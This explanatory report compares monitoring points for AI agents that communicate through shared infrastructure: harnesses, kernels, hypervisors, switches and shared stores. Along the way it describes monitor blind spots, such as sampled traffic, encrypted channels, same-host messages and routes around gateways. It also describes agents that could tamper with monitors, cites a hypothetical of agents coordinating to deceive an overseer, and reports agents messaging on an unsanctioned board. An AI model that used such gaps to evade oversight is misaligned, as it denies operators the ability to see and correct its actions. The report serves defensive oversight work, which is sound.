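# Where to place monitoring for AI agents that communicate through shared infrastructure

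## How do agents communicate through shared infrastructure, and where can a monitor sit?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on other systems. It works in a loop, reading files, running programs or sending network requests, then looking at the results and continuing. Organisations often run many agents on the same servers, networks and storage, and these agents can pass information to one another even if nobody planned for it. To oversee this exchange, an operator has to choose a monitoring point, a place in the infrastructure that records or checks the agents' activity. The options are the network switch, the software that runs virtual machines, the environment in which the agent runs, and the service that several agents use.

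Interactions between agents need monitoring even when each agent is checked separately. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They define a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either through direct channels or by modifying a shared environment. Interaction through the environment matters for monitoring because one agent can inform another without sending it anything.

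### Agents and the machines under them

A model on its own only produces output, usually text. The ordinary software around it, the harness, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and keeps its logs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary in much the same place. It counts the model plus basic parts such as memory and scaffolding as the agent, and treats the agent's tools and the other parties it deals with as its environment.

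Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own history, memory and tools. Instances can share hardware, and a server can process requests from several of them in a single batch. It is therefore more useful to locate an agent by its harness than by its model, which may run in another building. The endpoint is the environment the agent runs in, made up of the harness and the operating system under it.

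The endpoint itself can be split across two environments. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company started with that arrangement, then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting a string back, while the session log is kept outside both. In such a system, the harness determines what to run in one environment and the code runs in another, so a monitor in the first does not automatically cover the second.

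Endpoints usually run on some form of virtualisation. *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for Virtual Machine (VM) Protection* (Chandramouli, 2016), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts. The hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines (VMs) on one physical machine, called the host, and keeps them apart. Each VM is a simulated computer with its own operating system, its own share of processor, memory and storage, and at least one virtual network card. The virtual switch, also software on the host, forwards traffic between those cards and the host's physical network card, which is cabled to a physical switch.

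Containers divide a machine at a higher layer than VMs do. NIST (2017), in a bulletin on application containers, describes them as giving each application its own isolated view of one operating system. A container includes only the programs and libraries its application needs, and relies on the host's kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware) for the rest. Containers on the same host therefore share one kernel, possibly with no hypervisor beneath it, whereas each VM has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor.

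A shared service is a system that several agents can read or write, such as a file store, a database or a package repository. Shared services are a normal part of container deployments. Operators destroy and replace containers rather than update them, so NIST advises keeping data in stores outside the container, where the next version can access it. If an operator follows this advice by giving a fleet of agents a common store, the agents can also use it to leave data for each other.

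### Three hosts and four paths

A small deployment is enough to compare the monitoring points. Host 1 runs agents A and B in two VMs, connected by an ordinary virtual switch. Host 2 runs agents C and D in two containers on one kernel, with no hypervisor. Host 3 runs a file store that all four agents can use. One physical switch connects the three hosts. Each agent's harness runs in the same VM or container as its tools, so each agent has a single endpoint.

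| Path | Where the agents run | How the information travels |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Two VMs on Host 1 | Direct message |
| C to D | Two containers on Host 2 | Direct message |
| A to C | A VM on Host 1 and a container on Host 2 | Direct message |
| A to D | A VM on Host 1 and a container on Host 2 | A changes the file store on Host 3, and D reads the change |

The deployment is simpler than a real one. In particular, the four paths leave out the network traffic that a harness produces when it calls a model on other hardware.

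### The route of one message

Suppose A has written a parser and sends C the message "The parser is ready, please run the tests." For the part of the route that crosses the virtual network, we follow Chandramouli's account of how packets travel between hosts.

1. A's model produces text that contains a tool call, in this case a request to send the sentence to C's address.
2. A's harness reads the tool call, writes it to the log and runs it. A monitor in the harness can sit here.
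3. The program that carries out the call asks the VM's operating system to send the data. The operating system cuts the data into packets and puts a source and a destination address on each. A monitor in that operating system can sit here, still within the endpoint.
4. The packets leave through the VM's virtual network card and arrive at a port of the virtual switch. The hypervisor can place a filter between the card and the switch.
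5. The virtual switch looks at the destination. For a VM on the same switch, such as B's, it would forward the packets to another of its own ports. C is on another host, so the packets go to an uplink port and out through the physical network card. The virtual switch is a possible monitoring point, and so is the physical card if it is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor.
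6. The physical switch forwards the packets to Host 2. It too can hold a monitor, or send copies to one.
7. Host 2's kernel takes the packets from the physical card and delivers them to C's container. A monitor in the kernel can sit here.
8. C's harness adds the sentence to the text that C's model will read next. A monitor in this second harness has the last chance before the model reads it.

In the harness, the message is a sentence surrounded by the model's other output. In the operating system, it becomes data that a particular program is sending, and from the virtual network card onward it is a series of packets. The message's form at each point affects how much a monitor there can learn from it.

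Host 2's kernel is the operating system of both C's and D's endpoints, so a single monitor in that kernel is at the endpoint of both agents. On Host 1, the equivalent would take two monitors, one in each VM, or a single monitor in the hypervisor.

All of these points lie on a route that the packets would take anyway. An operator can add another point by rerouting traffic through a gateway, a service that agents' messages or tool calls must pass through and that can record or block them. In the example, the gateway would sit between step 2 and the recipient. A's harness would send the sentence to the gateway, which would forward it to C. If A can also reach C without the gateway, the gateway can't record or block the messages that bypass it.

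### Communication through a changed environment

A communicates with D indirectly, through a file. A's harness runs a tool call that saves the file, and the request crosses the virtual switch and the physical switch to Host 3, where the file store saves the contents. That completes the first network exchange. Later, D lists the directory, finds the file and reads it. A and D each connect to the store, seconds or days apart, but there is no connection between A and D.

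So there is no single message to follow from sender to recipient. A's request does not name D, and any agent with permission to read the file is a possible recipient. Changes that don't look like messages, such as a new row in a database or a new version of a package, can also pass information to another agent. To establish that A informed D, an overseer has to connect A's write with a later read by D. The shared service, the last of the possible monitoring points, is the natural place to record both.

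Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents on a shared message board. To an overseer, the agents appear to be having a harmless exchange with a human user, but they are coordinating to deceive him. The example is hypothetical, and the paper's stated purpose is to anticipate threats that have not yet been widely observed. The use of a shared service as a channel, at least, is no longer hypothetical. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026.

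### Recording and blocking

Some monitors only record what happens, while others can also stop it. This is an old distinction in network security. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) defines an intrusion detection system as software that watches events in a computer or network for signs of an incident, and an intrusion prevention system as software that can also try to stop the incident. Often the same product can do either, depending on its settings, and administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert.

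Blocking and recording monitors differ most in where they sit in the infrastructure. A blocking monitor must be in the message's path and decide before the message goes on, while a recording monitor can work from a copy. In Chandramouli's guide, firewalls do the blocking by comparing traffic with a set of rules and dropping what the rules forbid. For recording, the guide describes port mirroring, in which the hypervisor or virtual switch sends a copy of a VM's packets to an analysis program, which may run in another VM or on a separate machine in the physical network. Chandramouli recommends mirroring in addition to firewalls because a firewall only checks that traffic follows the rules, and permitted traffic can still be harmful.

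This seriously limits blocking for agents, because a rule that allows A to contact C lets through the sentence about the parser and anything else A writes to C. A monitor that judges the content needs more time, perhaps because a second model or a person has to read it, and agents that wait for that judgement work more slowly. Recording avoids the wait but only helps afterwards, when C may already have acted on what it read. An operator can combine the two on one path by blocking a short list of plainly forbidden actions and recording everything else.

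A recorder that breaks down leaves a gap in the operator's record but doesn't stop the agents. If a blocker breaks down, either the agents stop or their messages go through unchecked, and the operator has to decide beforehand which it will be.

### Coverage, cost and tamper resistance

Coverage is the share of communication paths, and of the content on them, that a monitoring point can observe. A monitoring point can observe a path without observing its content. For example, a flow record, which summarizes a network connection, might show that A contacted C at 14:02 and sent three kilobytes, but not what A sent. The share of paths observed doesn't measure safety by itself, because two agents that want to avoid a monitor need only one path that it misses.

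High coverage does not guarantee detection either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that coordination can be indistinguishable from ordinary interaction even when the overseer can observe all communication. Coverage therefore sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can detect, because the monitor may misinterpret the communication it observes.

NIST tells organisations to count both initial and maintenance costs over the life of a product, and lists performance and management as separate criteria. For agents, it makes sense to include under cost the processor time the monitor takes from the host, the delay it adds to each message, the storage for its records, and the hours people spend installing it, tuning it and reading its alerts. NIST expects most systems to need at least some tuning before they detect accurately.

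Tamper resistance is how hard it is for a monitored agent to disable, blind or falsify a monitor. NIST observes that attackers often target monitoring systems to avoid being detected or to get the sensitive information these systems hold, such as host configurations and known weaknesses. The second reason is relevant here because a monitor that stores the full content of every agent's messages gathers any sensitive information in them in one place. NIST's remedies include restricting network access to the monitor, sending the monitor's communications over a separate or encrypted network, and storing logs centrally as well as locally.

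This advice comes from NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which the bulletin summarises and which has never had a final revision. NIST retired a 2012 draft, explaining in 2022 that the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies or threats. The guide was written with intruders, malware and misbehaving users in mind. Unlike intruders and malware, agents are deliberately let in by the operator and given tools, often including the ability to run code on the machine where a monitor might sit. NIST treats the security of the monitoring product as part of "management", alongside reliability and scalability. For agents, it should be a separate criterion, because an agent may be able to reach the monitor.

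## What can a monitor at a network switch see?

A monitor at the physical switch observes traffic between machines. In the three-host example, this covers A's messages to C, A's writes to the file store, D's reads from it, and any calls the harnesses make to a model on other hardware. Messages between A and B, or between C and D, may not reach the switch because each pair shares a host. How much the operator learns from the traffic that does reach it depends on how the monitor receives its copy, whether the traffic is encrypted, and how well a network address identifies an agent.

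### Copies, summaries and samples

A physical tap is a device that copies everything a network cable carries to a monitor. On a fibre-optic cable, a simple tap splits off part of the light, so it needs no power and cannot fall behind. A tap covers only its own cable, but the operator doesn't always need one per host. Taps on the cables of Host 1 and Host 2 would capture all traffic between the three hosts, because every exchange involves at least one of those two.

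Port mirroring works on physical switches much as it does on virtual ones, with the switch sending copies through a port reserved for the monitor. This requires no new hardware in the cable, but the port may not have enough capacity for all the copies. A 10-gigabit cable can carry 10 gigabits per second in each direction, so copying both directions can take 20 gigabits per second, twice what a 10-gigabit port can send to the monitor. The switch then drops the excess copies, so the monitor's record is incomplete.

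Flow records are far smaller. The switch groups packets that have the same source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol, and keeps only each group's start time, end time, packet count and byte count. It usually exports the record after the connection ends or a timer runs out, which is too late to block anything.

Packet sampling records roughly one packet in every N, and often only that packet's first bytes. Network operators use it to estimate which machines send the most traffic. Many switches also compute their flow records from sampled packets, so they may have no flow record for a short connection.

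Suppose A sends C the sentence about the parser without encryption, and the whole exchange takes 20 packets.

| Method | What it keeps | What the operator has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | Every packet on one cable | The sentence |
| Port mirroring | Copies from chosen ports, minus any the switch drops | The sentence, unless the switch dropped that copy |
| Flow record | Addresses, ports, times and totals | A contacted C at 14:02 and sent three kilobytes |
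| 1-in-1,000 sampling | About one packet in a thousand | Usually nothing |

The last row follows from a short calculation. If the switch picks each packet independently with probability 1/N, it misses any one packet with probability 1 - 1/N, and it misses all n packets of a message with probability (1 - 1/N)^n. The chance that it catches at least one is therefore:

1 - (1 - 1/N)^n

For N = 1,000, the probability of catching at least one packet is 1 - 0.999^20, or about 2%, for a message of 20 packets, and about 86.5% for 2,000 packets, roughly a three-megabyte file. A would have to send around 35 of the 20-packet messages before the operator had an even chance of catching at least one packet.

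Even these figures overstate how much sampling reveals, because a copied packet may not contain any of the message. Most of the 20 packets set up the connection or acknowledge receipt, and if only one contains the sentence, the chance of copying it is one in a thousand. The operator would have, on average, two packets of the 2,000-packet file. Sampling was designed to find heavy traffic, but agents can coordinate with very little traffic.

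### What encryption leaves visible

Agents' software commonly encrypts its connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages, so a monitor at the switch can't read the content unless the operator decrypts the traffic at a gateway. Packets still carry readable addresses so that they can be delivered, and anyone on the route can record each packet's time, direction and size.

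The size is informative because modern TLS adds only a small constant to the length of the data, so a longer sentence produces a longer packet. The server's name used to be visible too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, points out that a newly standardised TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, now hides it. According to the standard, the extension isn't enough on its own, because an observer may still learn the server's identity from its address or from the lookup that translated its name into that address.

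Language models leak more than most services because they usually stream their answers, sending each word or fragment (a token) as soon as the model produces it. A single answer therefore gives an observer a long series of sizes and delays. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether that series reveals the topic of the user's question. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about their target topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, together with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and inserted extra spaces at random to stop providers from reusing stored answers. They then recorded the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and delays. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wording.

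McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. They put random guessing at about 50% on this measure. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives 98% for those 17, but its detailed results support only the lower figure. The weakest result was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Sending several tokens together made the topic harder to detect for some providers but not others. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% on them.

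McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for the case where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic. For the same 17 models, they projected 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, while finding 5 to 20% of the target conversations. This is the least reliable figure in the study, and they ask readers to interpret it conservatively. Each model was tested on fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, so even a perfect test result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for every target conversation.

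The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the results predate the fixes. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft's Azure service then did the same. Mistral added a similar field.

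Microsoft considers the attack on its own service no longer a practical risk. Padding lowered the attack's score on one Azure-hosted model only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but a few points matter a lot when the target is rare. The attack scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku without such padding, and at 10% recall its projected precision was 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct flag. The study's two other defences, sending tokens in batches of five and injecting fake packets, cut the score by similar amounts in tests on an OpenAI model. Fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic.

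The same fixes limit what an operator can learn by monitoring agents at the switch, because padding hides the sizes of an answer's packets from the operator as well as from attackers.

### Recognising agents and their tasks

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they alternate between writing, calling tools and waiting. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divided encrypted traffic between users and agents into short time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. An image-making agent, for example, sent a text description, paused, then produced a large burst of traffic. Their classifier was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five types of behaviour was under way. It also identified the agent from among 50 candidates with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866. Typical scores stayed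 above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that were not in the training data.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, bargaining and contract analysis. The observer saw only the times, sizes and directions of packets between the agents and their model, and had no access to messages between agents. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85% of the time when every agent could talk to every other, and 86% when a central planner coordinated them (chance was 10%). With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% and 78%, respectively.

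A's messages to B may stay inside Host 1, but if both agents call a model elsewhere, those calls cross the switch. The timing of those calls could suggest what A and B are working on, even if none of their messages to each other pass through the switch.

I would not expect the classifier to reach its published accuracy on a real switch, though. It chose among ten known tasks, and all the agents used one small model. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the observer knew where each task began and ended, but a busy agent may work on several tasks at once. When they trained the classifier on one form of team organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An operator can collect labelled examples from its own agents more easily than an eavesdropper could, but it has no examples of unplanned coordination.

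Canale and Soulis also raise practical objections to traffic analysis. It requires a capture point on the route and separate training for each agent and provider, and it returns a probability without identifying the program or user responsible. They also note that inferring topics comes uncomfortably close to reading content, which an organisation may have decided not to do. Finding that traffic resembles a coding task could give an overseer a reason to look at an agent's logs, but it can't establish what A told C.

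### Who sends how much to whom

An operator can learn something from encrypted traffic without a classifier by adding up how much data each sender sends to each recipient. A traffic matrix shows these totals, with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. The invented figures below are kilobytes sent in one hour, assuming that every agent has its own address.

| Sender | To A | To B | To C | To D | To file store |
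|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | not visible | 36 | 0 | 400 |
| B | not visible | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 0 | – | not visible | 15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | not visible | – | 10 |
| File store | 25 | 600 | 15 | 420 | – |

A and C sent each other similar amounts, as they might in a conversation. A also sent the store 400 kilobytes, and D received 420 from it. A may have left a file for D, but B received even more from the store, and the matrix doesn't show which files anyone read. A zero means that the switch forwarded nothing between two machines. Some cells are marked "not visible" instead because agents on the same host can exchange messages without using the switch, as A and B may be doing inside Host 1.

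Suppose that in the next hour the cell from B to C rises from 0 to 3. Three kilobytes is about 500 words of English, enough for detailed instructions, but it is so small beside the other figures that an alarm for large transfers would not go off. An alarm for new pairs would, provided the matrix comes from complete flow records. If the switch sampled 1 in 1,000 packets and the message took 20 packets, the cell would stay at zero 98% of the time.

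*Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) applies traffic matrices to agents in a simulated grid of open squares and walls. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, stays in the top left corner and maps the grid from the reports of subagents, which move around and observe only the three-by-three area around them. In the baseline, a fixed rule sends the nearest available subagent to the nearest unknown square, and the subagent plans its route from the squares it already knows. All messages between the orchestrator and its subagents pass through a function that imitates a network, determines whether each message arrives, and logs the result in a database.

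From these logs, the researchers built two matrices. One counts messages from the original sender to the final recipient, and the other counts every hop along the way. Each cell is a complex number:

A(i,j) = v + u√-1

Here v is the number of messages from i to j that arrived and u is the number that failed. A cell of 12 + 5√-1 would mean 12 deliveries and 5 failures. Counting failures is useful because agents often time out or abandon an exchange, and a matrix of only delivered messages would omit those attempts.

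Tsoukatos and colleagues compared four scenarios, changing only the way the agents communicated:

- In the baseline, messages had unlimited range and subagents spoke only to the orchestrator. Only the first row and first column contained traffic, so a message between two subagents would have stood out. The two matrices were identical.
- With a range of 20 squares, subagents relayed messages for one another. The matrix of senders and recipients kept its baseline shape, but the matrix of hops showed the relays.
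- In a hierarchy, two subagents reported to the orchestrator and passed orders to three others. The chain of command was plain in both matrices, and a message outside it would again have been conspicuous.
- With relays and a range of only five squares, many messages failed, and the failure counts recorded how often subagents lost touch.

These demonstrations show what a matrix looks like when everything goes as designed. The paper doesn't test whether a monitor would notice an agent breaking the expected pattern. It also doesn't use a real network or a large fleet, and the researchers leave runs with thousands of subagents and use in working agent systems to future work. They mention a language model as a possible replacement for the fixed rule but report no separate results for one. Agents that choose their own contacts would probably produce a much less tidy matrix.

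The simulated network also records who wrote each message, who should finally receive it and whether it arrived, whereas a switch has the addresses on the packets. If A asks C to pass a message to another machine, the switch forwards two separate connections, and the operator has to work out that they belong together. A monitor at the switch can often detect a connection attempt that gets no answer, but an accepted connection doesn't prove that the other agent read the message.

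### From an address to an agent

In the worked matrix, every agent had its own address, but agents often share one outside address through address translation. The device or host doing the translation replaces the private source address on each outgoing packet with the shared one, assigns a port number, and keeps a table to return replies to the right endpoint. Container software often does this by default. If Host 2 does it for C and D, packets from both agents reach the physical switch with Host 2's address as their source.

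The rows and columns for C and D then merge. The file store appears to send 435 kilobytes to Host 2, and the monitor can't distinguish the 420 that went to D from the 15 that went to C. Port numbers separate the connections but don't identify which container owns each one. To work that out, the operator needs Host 2's translation records. The monitor's clock must also agree with the host's, because the host reuses port numbers. A monitor on the containers' side of the translation would avoid the problem, but it would have to be inside Host 2.

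Addresses are also reused. When an operator destroys a container and starts another, the new one may get the old address, so yesterday's matrix and today's can describe different agents under the same label. Chan and colleagues note more generally that an IP address (the numerical address on a packet) may not reliably identify an agent instance, because it may change or have several users. Even if each VM had a permanent address, two agents inside it would share that address with each other and with any ordinary program running beside them. Canale and Soulis describe the same limit in companies, where an approved application's connections to a model provider look like an unapproved script's connections to the same provider, because the packets don't identify the program that sent them.

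The destination address can be ambiguous too. Many providers sit behind content-delivery networks, which use the same address for many unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs on Windows computers and matches an address with the names the computer recently looked up. For providers on shared addresses, the match worked only while the computer still had the name stored, which was between one and five minutes. Some providers are easier to identify. Anthropic, for example, documents an address range for its programming interface, so a connection to that range identifies the provider even though TLS hides the content. But if an agent reaches models through a reseller, the address belongs to the reseller. If the model runs on the agent's own machine, there is no model traffic for the switch to forward.

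An operator with its own data centre can reduce this uncertainty by giving each endpoint a fixed address, avoiding address translation before the switch and logging every change. It has far less control over agents on staff laptops, which often connect from outside the company's network.

### Separate channels for agents

An operator could give agents their own route instead of trying to recognise them in mixed traffic. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic when they use a digital service such as a payment system. A channel could be a special software interface, or it could be built into the network through a reserved block of IP addresses or separate routing. Chan and colleagues compare the idea with the guest network on a Wi-Fi router and with payment companies' isolation of systems that handle card data.

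A separate channel for agents would let a service measure their activity separately and apply rules to it. If harmful text began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel and leave the human one open. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use the channel by offering higher rate limits than on the human interface. A service could also look for users who act faster than people can and monitor them more closely.

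Chan and colleagues themselves doubt that agent traffic could be cleanly separated from other traffic. An agent can write a program that contacts a service, and it is unclear whether that program's traffic should count as the agent's. They add that if agents come to handle a large share of digital interactions, most software may be connected to an agent in some way. They are less concerned about other users entering the agent channel, because its rules would apply to them too. It would be more serious if agents stayed outside the channel, because neither the monitoring nor an emergency shutdown would affect them there.

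This objection is strongest on the open internet, where a service has to accept traffic from unknown senders. In the three-host deployment, the operator can reserve a block of addresses for the agents' machines and treat everything from that block as agent traffic, including traffic from any program A writes and runs in its own VM. The objection applies again if A can start a program on a machine outside the block, because the program's packets would come from an ordinary address and contain nothing to show a monitor at the switch that an agent was responsible.

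## What can a monitor in the hypervisor see?

A monitor in the hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines above it and watch the traffic between them. In the three-host example, it can see A and B on Host 1, including the messages between them that never reach the physical switch. It can't see C and D because their containers run without a hypervisor.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, proposed this position to avoid a trade-off between visibility and resistance to attack. A monitor on the host has a good view of the software there, but an intruder who takes over the host can often take over the monitor too. A monitor on the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer what is happening inside the host from its traffic. Garfinkel and Rosenblum put the monitored system in a VM and the monitor outside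 it, where it could still examine the system's memory, an approach they called virtual machine introspection (VMI).

### Isolation, inspection and interposition

Isolation protects the monitor, because an intruder with full control of one VM can't reach the hypervisor or another VM unless the hypervisor has a flaw. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that a hypervisor is simple enough to get right, and pointed to two research hypervisors of around 30,000 lines of code. *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) makes a similar point about the Xen hypervisor, which has less than a twelfth as many lines of code as the Linux kernel.

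A monitor in the hypervisor can read all the memory, processor registers and virtual devices that a VM uses, because the hypervisor manages them. The monitor doesn't have to go through the VM's operating system, which an intruder may control.

Interposition means intervening when a particular event occurs. Some operations in a VM, such as changing the settings of its network card, pass control to the hypervisor anyway, and the hypervisor can notify the monitor before the VM continues. The hypervisor can also make part of the VM's memory read-only, so that any attempt to change it halts the VM. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used interposition to stop attacks, although *Emerging Security Challenges of Cloud Virtual Infrastructure* (2016) later described introspection as limited to passive monitoring.

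A monitor can examine the VM at fixed intervals or when an event occurs, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) uses this distinction to classify such systems. Checking at intervals is simpler but can miss short-lived data. If a piece of text is in memory for half a second and the monitor takes a snapshot every ten seconds, the chance of catching it is 5%. Waiting for events avoids the gaps between checks, but each event interrupts the VM, so frequent events can slow it badly.

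### Livewire and its tests

Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire from a modified version of VMware Workstation, a commercial hypervisor. It had a library that translated raw memory into facts about the operating system, and a set of short programs that checked those facts. Four of the programs ran at intervals:

- One compared the processes and network settings in the VM's memory with those reported by the VM's own tools. A difference suggested that an intruder had altered the tools to hide something.
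- Another computed a fingerprint of each running program's code and compared it with the fingerprint of a clean copy.
- A third searched all of the VM's memory for strings of text from known attack tools.
- The last looked for programs using raw sockets, a low-level form of network access common in hidden backdoors.

The other two programs responded to events. One halted the VM if anything tried to change protected parts of its kernel, and the other stopped the network card from entering the mode that packet sniffers use to capture other machines' traffic.

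To test Livewire, Garfinkel and Rosenblum installed publicly available attack tools in a Linux VM, one at a time, and restored the VM after each. The paper's text mentions nine attacks, but its results table lists eight. The string search found every tool for which it had a string. The comparison with the VM's own tools was especially effective against rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's activity. The memory protection stopped all the kernel backdoors from installing.

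These results show that introspection can work, but they don't give a detection rate for new attacks. The tools predated Livewire, so their makers had no reason to evade it, and the string search worked only on known tools. The search also raised false alarms at first because the string "adore", the name of one rootkit, had worked well for searching files but was too general for searching all memory.

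Garfinkel and Rosenblum measured no slowdown from the event-driven programs while unpacking the Linux source code, a task that triggered none of them. The interval checks slowed a second task, copying the source code. More frequent checks generally slowed it more, but the effect became erratic at short intervals.

### From bytes in memory to a message

Livewire needed its translation library because of the semantic gap, the difference between the raw data a low-level monitor sees and the meaning an overseer needs. A monitor outside a VM sees memory pages and disk blocks, which the operating system uses to build processes, files and connections.

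Suppose A sends B the sentence "The parser is ready, please run the tests." The sentence takes up 42 bytes in a common text encoding, and A's VM might have four gigabytes of memory, about a hundred million times as much. To interpret the sentence, the monitor has to work through several layers.

| What the monitor has | What it needs to get further |
|---|---|
| The bytes 54 68 65 20 70 61 72 73 65 72 and so on, at some address | The text encoding |
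| "The parser is ready, please run the tests." | The kernel's list of processes, and the memory that belongs to each |
| The sentence, in the memory of A's harness | The kernel's records of the harness's files and connections |
| The sentence, in a harness that has a connection to B | The layout of the harness's own data |
| A tool call from A's model to send B this sentence | Nothing more |

The first ten bytes spell "The parser", so a monitor that already has the sentence can search for it directly. But this search can fail by accident. If the model puts one curly quotation mark in the sentence, a Python harness will normally store every character in at least two bytes, and a search for the original bytes will miss that copy.

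Memory may also hold several copies of the sentence, for example in the model's reply, the harness's conversation history and a log entry waiting to be written to disk. The monitor can't determine from the text alone who wrote it or whether the harness sent it. It looks up where this version of the kernel keeps its list of processes. Each entry in the list leads to a page table, which maps the process's addresses to locations in the VM's memory. The monitor can go through these tables to find which process holds the sentence.

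The process's entry also leads to its open files and network connections. The monitor can read a connection's record to find the address at the other end, which in this case is B's. The same method works for files. *A Low-overhead Kernel Object Monitoring Approach for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2019) describes an earlier system, CFWatcher, that follows the kernel's records of chosen files and intercepts every access to them. If two agents in one VM exchange information through a local file, such a monitor could record both the write and the read.

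Livewire's library could provide information about processes and connections because it was based on a program for examining crashed Linux systems, which already included the necessary details of the kernel. Monitoring another operating system would have required a different library.

The last step in the table requires knowledge of the harness as well. The harness stores the conversation as objects in Python, JavaScript or another language, so whoever builds the monitor needs to know how that language arranges objects in memory and which objects hold tool calls. *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (2018) describes the main problem with introspection as the need to know the internals of both operating systems and applications. For agents, this could mean recurring work, since any update to the harness can change the layout.

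*Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) uses machine learning to automate the translation, applying it first to the raw memory of OpenSSH, a program for encrypted remote access, and then to that of whole VMs. In *SoK*, an earlier review of the field, Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014) conclude that much of the progress on the semantic gap came from trusting the VM's operating system again. That trust weakens the original reason for moving the monitor out of the VM.

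Introspection has one large advantage over a monitor at the network switch, because it can read text before encryption. TLS encrypts the sentence A sends to B, but A's harness must have it in readable form first. Livewire's string search found some attack tools in the memory of an encrypted-connection program while they were still downloading. *Emerging Security Challenges of Cloud Virtual Infrastructure* nevertheless argues that handling encrypted traffic will continue to require software inside the VM. Both positions are reasonable, because a monitor may not find the text reliably or in time even when it is in memory. The text is somewhat easier to find with agents than with most software, since a harness typically keeps the conversation in memory to send to the model again at the next step.

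### Helpers inside the virtual machine

A helper inside the VM can narrow the semantic gap by reporting processes, files or tool calls directly to a monitor outside. *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* (2014) calls designs with such helpers intrusive and those without non-intrusive. It warns that a helper exposes part of the monitor to malicious users of the VM, who can then detect and subvert it more easily.

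One compromise is to leave only small hooks in the VM. *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (Sharif, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier system, Lares, whose hooks intercepted events and passed them to a security tool in a separate VM. Each event required a switch from the monitored VM to the hypervisor, on to the other VM, and back again. Sharif and colleagues considered this too slow for anything but infrequent events.

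Secure In-VM Monitoring (SIM) puts the whole monitor inside the VM, in a region of memory that the hypervisor protects. The monitor can read the VM's memory, but the VM's own software can't read or change the monitor and can enter it only through fixed gates. Hooks in the kernel lead to these gates. The processor can switch to the protected region without involving the hypervisor, so SIM avoids the switches through the hypervisor that make Lares slow.

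Tests of SIM used a Windows XP guest and two monitors, each run both in SIM and from a separate VM. The first monitor checked every new process against a list of permitted programs. It added 690% to the time needed to create a process when run from a separate VM, and 13% when run in SIM. The second monitor intercepted every system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. It slowed a set of ordinary programs by an average of 46.1% from a separate VM and 4.15% in SIM.

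Processors have changed a lot since 2009, so these figures are a better guide to the difference between the designs than to current overhead. They also involve far more frequent events than an agent's tool calls. A busy program can make thousands of system calls per second, whereas a harness might make one tool call every few seconds. Even a slow switch to another VM would add little to each tool call. It would be harder to place the hook, which has to go into the harness rather than the kernel.

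SIM doesn't remove the semantic gap either. Its monitor can't safely call functions in the VM's kernel, because an intruder may have altered them, so it still has to interpret the kernel's data itself.

### Watching the virtual switch

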